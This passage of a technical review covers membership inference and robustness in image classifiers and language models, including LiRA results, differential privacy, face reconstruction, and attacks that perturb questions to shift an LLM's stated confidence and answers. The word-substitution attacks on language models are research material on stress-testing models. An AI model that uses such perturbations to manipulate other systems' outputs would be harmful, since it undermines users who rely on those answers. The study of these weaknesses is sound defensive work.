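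They also fitted their training data poorly, classifying only 75–90% of clean training images correctly. Song and colleagues suspected that this was why they leaked so little, and tested the idea by training small networks on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which is easier to fit than the full dataset. The attack on the ordinary network was right 71.5% of the time. Duality training raised this to 76.2% at a perturbation limit of 0.25/255 and 78.5% at 0.75/255. At 1.5/255, when the network had begun to misclassify some of its clean training images, the attack's accuracy fell to 72.7%. A stricter defence therefore increased leakage only while the network could still fit the training images under that defence.

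### Perturbation size and training data

Standard adversarial training on all of CIFAR-10 showed the same rise but not the fall, because the network was large enough to fit its training images at every limit tested.

| Limit in training | Adversarial accuracy, training / test data | Best attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 99.99% / 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 99.9% / 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 96.1% / 46.6% | 75.7% |

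Each row measures adversarial accuracy at the perturbation limit used in training. As the gap in this accuracy between training and test data widens from 18 to 50 percentage points, the membership attack improves. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact limit. On Yale Face, the attacks worked best at 9/255 or 10/255 against networks trained at 8/255.

Leakage also grew with the share of training images that were altered. The best attack was right 57.4% of the time when none were altered, 67.2% when half were, and 72.2% when three quarters were.

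More training data should reduce membership leakage, because each image then has less influence and robustness is more likely to carry over to new images. Choquette-Choo and colleagues' results support this for ordinary networks. Song and colleagues did not vary the amount of data separately. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network leaked much more when they trained it on a fifth of the images, but they also changed its design.

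### Testing robust models with LiRA

Song and colleagues measured the average accuracy of their attacks, mostly with a single threshold for all images. Carlini and colleagues later warned that researchers would need to re-examine many questions they had studied with such attacks. Li and colleagues re-examined adversarial training by running LiRA with 128 networks for each training method.

They included adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which makes small worst-case changes to the network's weights as well as to the image during training. This favours networks whose loss barely rises when their weights change slightly. In the table, robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255, and "members found" is LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

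| Training | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-100, robust accuracy | CIFAR-100, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Standard adversarial | 38.8% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.4% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

Every robust network leaked more on average than the ordinary one, which confirms the main result of Song and colleagues under a stronger attack. But among the robust networks, the least robust leaked the most. Compared with standard adversarial training, AWP improved robustness by about seven percentage points on both datasets and greatly reduced leakage. Its leakage on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across networks, so it may have leaked hardly more than ordinary training.

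AWP also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on clean training images from 99.2% to 93.2%, while test accuracy stayed at about 82%. On SVHN, however, it slightly reduced both leakage and robustness, so it doesn't always improve privacy and robustness together.

The relative increase in leakage is smaller when measured with LiRA. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training multiplied the advantage by 3.5 in the tests of Song and colleagues, but by only 2.2 with LiRA. One reason is that LiRA identifies many of the ordinary networks' training images that a single threshold misses. The two sets of tests also used different networks and training sets. Most of these networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, and according to Jebreel and Sánchez, tests on such networks overstate how well LiRA works against well-regularised models.

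The increase didn't affect all images equally. Li and colleagues plotted LiRA's two confidence curves for three CIFAR-100 images. Adversarial training pushed the curves apart for an easily learned picture of a raccoon, but made little difference for an unusual picture of a camel, which was already exposed. Adversarial training may therefore expose people whose data is typical and would have been partly protected in an ordinary model.

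### Reducing leakage without losing robustness

If the leak comes from the gap in robustness between training and new data, closing that gap should reduce both adversarial vulnerability and membership leakage. Song and colleagues tested a penalty that keeps the mean and covariance of the logits similar for clean and altered images. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised adversarial test accuracy from 68.1% to 78.7% and reduced the best membership attack's accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5%. The robust network then leaked less than the ordinary one, at least to these threshold attacks. Clean test accuracy fell by about four percentage points.

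On Yale Face, the penalty also improved robustness and privacy, but the attacker's advantage was still more than twice what it was against the ordinary network. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict is fundamental, but the Fashion-MNIST result shows that it isn't inevitable for every dataset and attack.

Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, tried to reduce leakage by adding another penalty to adversarial training:

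total loss = average loss + λ × variance of the losses in the batch

They wanted to limit what the network memorises from high-risk examples. Calculating memorisation scores directly requires training thousands of networks, so they used each example's loss as a substitute. On CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between loss and memorisation score was 0.50 for training images and 0.78 for test images.

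| Data | Training | Robust accuracy, without / with DeMem | Members found by LiRA, without / with DeMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 36.0% / 35.0% | 20.3% / 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 44.4% / 42.9% | 12.1% / 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 15.8% / 15.6% | 67.2% / 64.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 18.9% / 16.8% | 52.6% / 47.8% |

DeMem reduced membership leakage by a useful amount on CIFAR-10, with a small loss of robustness. On CIFAR-100 the reduction was modest, and with TRADES robust accuracy fell by about a ninth. Luo and Li did not compare these models with an ordinarily trained network, so their results don't show how much of the leakage due to adversarial training DeMem removes.

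Their explanation is also doubtful. Under the formula, each example's gradient is multiplied by

1 + 2λ × (its loss − average loss)

Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1, and λ is 0.5. The first three get a weight of 0.5 and the hard one gets 2.5, so training puts more emphasis on fitting the example that DeMem is meant to protect. DeMem may instead reduce leakage by fitting the easy examples less closely. That would be consistent with the finding that adversarial training mainly exposes typical images, but Luo and Li did not test this explanation.

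### Does differential privacy make models less robust?

Differential privacy limits leakage directly, but adding it to adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy. In Luo and Li's CIFAR-10 tests, using DP-SGD with standard adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 81.3% to 38.6% and robust accuracy from 36.0% to 23.9%.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) examines how DP-SGD affects robustness without adversarial training, using two small networks trained on MNIST with various clipping lengths and noise levels. The table gives the Euclidean size of the perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to succeed on every image tested, so a higher number suggests a more robust network.

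| Clipping length | Noise level | LeNet | Custom network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

LeNet was less robust with every private setting. The custom network was slightly more robust with a clipping length of 1 but much less robust with a length of 10. DP-SGD multiplies the noise level by the clipping length, so with the other training settings unchanged, the formal privacy guarantee depends only on the noise level. At a noise level of 1.3, the custom network had the same guarantee with both clipping lengths, but one robustness result was three times the other, so the strength of the guarantee doesn't determine how robust the network will be.

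Some private networks looked more robust than they were because of gradient masking. In one of them, most gradients were exactly zero and the rest were extremely large. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed a perturbation of 1.82 on this network, compared with 1.20 on the ordinary network. But the boundary attack, which uses only predicted labels, changed 82.7% of the private network's predictions within a distance of 1, compared with 19.1% of the ordinary network's.

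*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu, 2022) reports the opposite result on CIFAR-10. With ε = 2 and well-chosen settings, private training gave 72% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance, nine percentage points above the non-private network. With a pretrained network, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 was 69%, 16 points above the non-private version. If δ is negligible, ε = 2 means that no membership attack can have a true-positive rate above 0.74% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That guarantee doesn't cover the public data used for pretraining.

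The non-private network's implied robust accuracy of 53% at 4/255 is surprisingly high, since few predictions of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks withstood perturbations of that size in the tests described earlier. Pretraining may have made Bu's networks more robust, or the attack may have been weaker. Because DP-SGD can mask gradients, the result would be more convincing if it also held against label-only attacks. According to Bu, robustness depends mainly on pretraining, the training settings and the choice of private optimiser. Differences in these may explain much of the disagreement with the MNIST results.

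### Reconstructing faces is a different privacy risk

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) also describes a trade-off between privacy and robustness, but for model inversion rather than membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker with full access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. Torp and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate network recognised the right person in it.

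They attribute the risk to the kind of features a network uses. Some features that help it classify faces are visible to people, such as the shape of a nose. Others, called non-robust features, are faint patterns that predict the right person but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. An attacker can get little that looks like a face from a network that relies on non-robust features.

For one ResNet-152, a defence based on transfer learning reduced the success rate of reconstruction attacks from 88.2% to 19.0%, but it also made the network much more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.0005, or about 0.13/255, fell from 89.9% to zero. Across 18 undefended and defended networks, robust accuracy at such small limits, together with clean accuracy, accounted for about 93% of the variation in reconstruction success. The relationship did not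 hold for defences that block the attack's gradients.

To test whether non-robust features cause the protection, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They altered a photograph of one person so that the network recognised someone else, then trained the network to give that second person's name. They randomly chose five of ten networks for this treatment. Reconstruction success fell from 84% to 6.5%.

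Protection against reconstruction doesn't imply protection against membership inference. In another experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the names attached to the training photographs. The network memorised 99.6% of the shuffled names, but the attack could no longer reconstruct recognisable faces. The network's accuracy on test photographs was 0.1%, so an attacker who knew a photograph's assigned name could infer membership with more than 99% accuracy by checking whether the network gave that name.

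## Do these findings hold for language models?

A language model is also a classifier, but it makes a separate prediction for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The classes are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the probability of the token that actually comes next corresponds to true-class confidence in an image classifier. A text of 200 tokens therefore gives a membership attacker about 200 confidence values that must be combined into one score.

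Language models are also trained differently. Some of the image networks described earlier went through their training data hundreds of times, whereas a language model usually goes through its data about once during pretraining, the stage in which it learns from its main body of text. Unless the data contain copies of a text, pretraining can raise the model's confidence in it only once. Fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage on a smaller dataset, often repeats the examples.

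A user can also ask a chat model to state its confidence in an answer as a number. The model generates this number as text rather than calculating it from the answer's logits with a formula.

### Membership scores from token probabilities

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared five ways of turning token probabilities into a membership score. For all five, a lower score suggests that the text was in the training data. The simplest is the loss, averaged over the T tokens of the text:

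loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Suppose a model reads two texts of ten tokens each. In the first, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to eight tokens and 0.01 to the other two, so the average loss is (8 × 0.105 + 2 × 4.605) / 10, or about 1.0. In the second, it assigns every token a probability of 0.37. The average loss is again about 1.0, so this measure can't distinguish the two texts.

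The Min-K% score averages −log p over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. It is based on the idea that an unfamiliar text is likely to contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probabilities, even if the rest are easy to predict. With K = 20, the score is 4.6 for the first text and 1.0 for the second, so the second looks more like a member.

Repetitive text has a low loss in almost any model, so its low loss is weak evidence of membership. The compression-normalised score accounts for this by dividing the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. If two texts both have a loss of 1 but compress to 25 and 50 bytes, their scores are 0.04 and 0.02, so the second looks more like a member.

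The other two scores compare the model's loss on a text with a second measurement. The reference score subtracts a different language model's loss on the same text. A text with a loss of 2.0 is more likely to be training data if the other model's loss is 2.6 than if it is 1.9. The neighbourhood score subtracts the model's average loss on similar texts, which are made by replacing a few words in the original.

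### Near-chance results on pretrained models

Duan and colleagues ran these attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models were pretrained on the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. The Pile has separate training and test sets, so members and non-members could come from the same sources and period.

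The attacks did little better than chance. For the largest model trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents, the AUROC over the whole collection ranged from 0.511 for the neighbourhood score to 0.558 for the reference score. The AUROC for the loss was 0.513. Larger models were slightly easier to attack, and removing duplicates from the training data made the attacks weaker. GitHub code was the only source on which any attack had an AUROC above 0.6, and the highest was 0.72.

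Earlier studies had reported AUROCs above 0.7 on pretrained models, using members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues reproduced this time gap with Wikipedia, using articles from before March 2020 as members and articles created from August 2023 onwards as non-members. In a separate test, they kept the original period but chose only non-members that shared little wording with the training data, meaning that at most 20% of a text's seven-word sequences appeared there.

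| Score | Same period | Same period, little shared wording | Later non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Compression-normalised | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The figures are AUROCs for the same 12-billion-parameter model, and only the choice of non-members changed. New articles contain names, events and phrases that hardly existed when the model was trained, so the model's loss is higher on them than on older articles, even those outside the training data. A threshold set on such a test mostly detects when a text was written. It would wrongly flag many old texts as training data, which matters to an author trying to show that a company trained on a particular book. Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they don't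 claim that dates explain the whole difference.

They give two explanations for the near-chance results. The first is that a single pass over a huge dataset leaves little trace of any one text. In another family of models, the attacks improved steadily with the number of training epochs. The second is that members and non-members share a lot of wording. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data. But shared wording alone can't explain the differences between sources, because GitHub had the highest overlap, at 77%, and was also the easiest source to attack.

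The overlap creates another problem, which is rare with photographs. A training text with one word changed is formally a non-member, although it still contains almost everything in the original. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in each of a set of members and ran the reference attack with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real non-members. The attack flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, it flagged 4% of the altered scientific papers and 8% of the altered Wikipedia articles. An auditor who has only a paraphrase of a leaked document could easily conclude that the model was not trained on the document.

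### Attacks with many reference models

These attacks had no equivalent of LiRA's shadow models, so they might have failed because they were weak rather than because the models didn't leak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by pretraining more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, an early language model. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of up to 100 million texts from C4, a large collection of web text. They then ran LiRA on the loss, with 128 reference models (their term for shadow models) for each attack.

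For the main test, the researchers trained models of several sizes for one epoch with 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from an influential rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

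LiRA clearly beat chance at every size but never reached an AUROC of 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling their number from 128 to 256 raised the AUROC by only 0.2%. Sharing one pool among all the models probably didn't hide any leakage, because Jälkö and colleagues found that this practice makes attacks look stronger than they are.

The uneven pattern across sizes is harder to interpret. In another experiment, the AUROC for the 140-million-parameter model after one epoch was only 0.573. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning rate. If one training setting can change the result by 0.1, the dip at 489 million parameters may be weak evidence about the effect of model size. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more, although repeated runs varied considerably.

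LiRA's individual predictions were unreliable on the 140-million-parameter model. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members and 287 were not. The model had trained on about 7 million texts, and about as many were left out. If the 1,000 were selected from all of these texts, the attack had a true-positive rate of 0.010% and a false-positive rate of 0.004%. Even a score in the top 1,000 thus raised the odds of membership by a factor of only 2.5. If a tenth of the candidates had been members instead of half, only 22% of the flagged texts would have been members. At that base rate, LiRA's membership predictions on the least regularised CIFAR-10 networks were still correct more than 90% of the time.

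Longer texts and texts used late in training tended to be easier to identify. But whether the attack identified a given text also depended heavily on chance. For each member, Hayes and colleagues estimated the probability that the attack would identify it, and this probability varied from run to run with an average standard deviation of 0.14. For many texts it was close to 0.5, so a different order of training batches could change the result.

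Training repeatedly on the same data increased the leakage. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUROC of 0.620 after one epoch on a dataset and 0.744 after two epochs on half of it, with the same total number of training tokens. For the 140-million-parameter model, ten epochs raised the AUROC from 0.573 to 0.797. But the attack improved mostly at higher false-positive rates, and at very low ones it sometimes found fewer members after more epochs.

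These results suggest that fine-tuning on a small dataset for several epochs exposes its members more than pretraining does. Duan and colleagues note that earlier successful attacks had mostly targeted models trained for more than ten epochs. The evidence for today's largest models is indirect, since few researchers could afford to train 128 copies of one. These models have far more parameters than any that Hayes and colleagues trained, which should increase leakage if the data stay the same, but developers also train them on far more text, so it is unclear whether they leak more.

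Identifying a member is also different from recovering its text. Hayes and colleagues gave the 140-million-parameter model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 correctly identified members and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. The highest probability for any member was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of recovering that text.

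### Correct but fragile answers

A language model answering a multiple-choice question works much like the image classifiers described earlier, with the answer options as its classes. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.42 and another option 0.38, the logit margin is only log(0.42/0.38), or 0.10, and a small change in the question could change the answer. If the remaining 0.58 were instead spread evenly over three other options, the margin would be 0.78.

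FragileFlow, the training method of Li and colleagues, penalises a model for giving probability to wrong options when the margin is small. For each altered question, it multiplies the probability of the wrong options by a weight. The weight is close to 1 if the margin is below a cutoff or the answer is wrong, and close to 0 if the margin is well above the cutoff. Averaging these weighted probabilities for each correct option shows which one loses the most probability to wrong options. A second measure is higher when the losses follow a pattern, such as several correct options losing probability to the same wrong option.

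Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models and Mistral-7B on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and everyday reasoning questions (CommonsenseQA). They added FragileFlow to three existing training methods and tested the models on questions with typing errors, distracting text or a changed format. Both measures fell in all 18 comparisons. This was expected because FragileFlow trains the model to reduce one measure directly, and the other is closely related.

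Accuracy provides more independent evidence. On altered questions whose correct answer was the option the model handled worst, accuracy rose in 16 of 18 comparisons. The average change across all 18 was an increase of 2.7 percentage points. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 9.4 points, and many were smaller than the variation between the three training runs.

None of these changes to the questions came from a search for the most damaging wording. Li and colleagues did search for the most damaging changes to images when they attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. Accuracy on the worst class was zero or close to it on two of the three image collections, with or without FragileFlow. FragileFlow also comes with a theorem that limits the error rate on the worst option, but only if small changes to the model's parameters hardly change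 its scores. Training encourages this stability, but the experiments do not show that the model is as stable as the theorem requires.

### Comparing sensitivity with uncertainty

A low margin identifies fragile answers only if the model's uncertainty rises where its answers are unstable. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose to measure any mismatch directly:

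score = sensitivity − λ × entropy

Sensitivity is the average difference between the model's output distribution for the original question and its distributions for slightly reworded versions. The score is sensitivity minus entropy multiplied by a constant, λ. In one of the paper's examples, a question has a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02. With λ = 1, the score is 0.32, which indicates an unstable answer that the model gives with near certainty. After training with the paper's method, the sensitivity is 0.11 and the entropy is 0.14, so the score is −0.03.

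Hiremath and Hiremath propose that a system decline to answer when the score is above a threshold. This rule catches only instability that the model's uncertainty doesn't reflect. An answer with a sensitivity of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.5 has a score of zero, so the system would give it even though it is both unstable and uncertain. They therefore suggest combining the score with a limit on entropy. The score also misses ambiguous questions if the model gives the same confident answer however they are worded.

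On question answering, the trained model's score reportedly predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.658 for checking whether repeated answers agree. Accuracy on reworded questions rose from 61.8% with ordinary training to 73.1%, and expected calibration error fell from 14.2% to 5.8%. But the results are reported without naming the language models or datasets, so nobody can check or repeat them. The AUROC comparison also changes both the training and the score.

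Hiremath and Hiremath claim that the score sets an upper limit on the error rate under the worst rewording, but their proof has two errors. It replaces the worst-case sensitivity with the average, which is never larger and may be much smaller. If 99 rewordings leave an answer unchanged and one reverses it, the average sensitivity is low, but an attacker needs only that one. The proof also reverses an inequality involving entropy. The score is a reasonable way to try to detect unacknowledged instability, but the upper limit remains unproven.

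### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial systems don't reveal their token probabilities, so users often have to ask the model how confident it is. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested how small changes to a question affect the confidence a model states. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both several generations old by 2026. The questions came from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical examinations) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning).

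If an attack lowers the probability of an image classifier's top class far enough, another class overtakes it and the prediction changes. A language model's stated confidence can change independently of its answer. An attack could lower the stated confidence from 90% to 60% without changing the answer, or change the answer while the stated confidence stays at 90%.

One attack removes each word of the question in turn to measure how much the stated confidence depends on it, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms. A simpler attack randomly replaces, swaps or removes words and searches for changes that lower the stated confidence. Both are meant to keep the question's meaning. Across all 24 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the synonym attack lowered average confidence by 5.8 percentage points and the random attack by 7.6. The study's headline figure of up to 30%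 is therefore an extreme case.

The answers changed much more than the confidence did. The table gives the results of the random attack on GPT-3.5. With the first prompt, the model reasons before it gives an answer and a confidence. With the second, it also states a confidence for each step.

| Questions | Prompt | Stated confidence, before / after | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
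|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Reasoning | 92.2% / 90.1% | 19.0% | 60.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Confidence per step | 68.8% / 58.7% | 28.1% | 72.3% |
| MedMCQA | Reasoning | 96.6% / 94.8% | 24.0% | 71.8% |
| MedMCQA | Confidence per step | 63.6% / 52.9% | 43.2% | 77.0% |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 95.1% / 91.6% | 29.5% | 85.2% |
| StrategyQA | Confidence per step | 85.5% / 66.9% | 41.1% | 87.8% |

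The clearest case is GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA with a prompt that asked only for an answer and a confidence. The attack lowered the stated confidence on 9% of the questions but changed 22% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Most of the changed answers therefore came with no drop in confidence. Average confidence fell only from 94.1% to 93.4%, so a system that accepted answers above 90% would have had almost no warning.

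Wrong answers changed far more often than correct ones in every row. On StrategyQA, a changed wrong answer normally becomes a correct one, so these corrections would have offset most of the correct answers lost. The percentages for the first prompt are consistent with 43 correct answers lost and 46 wrong ones corrected out of 200 questions, which would leave accuracy about the same. The attack searched for lower confidence rather than wrong answers, so these results aren't evidence that the model could withstand an attacker trying to cause errors.

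Some of the changes may also have been justified, because removing or replacing a word can alter a question's meaning even if the two versions pass an automatic similarity check. Obadinma and Zhu also report that up to 100% of correct answers changed. The 100% figure, for Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA, means little because the percentages imply that the model had answered fewer than ten of the questions correctly in those tests.

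Asking for a confidence at each step produced lower confidence even before an attack, and the attacks lowered it further. That could make the confidence more useful as a warning, but the answers were no more stable. With GPT-3.5, more of the correct answers changed under this prompt on all three question sets. Obadinma and Zhu also tried common defences and found that most either did not help or made the problem worse.
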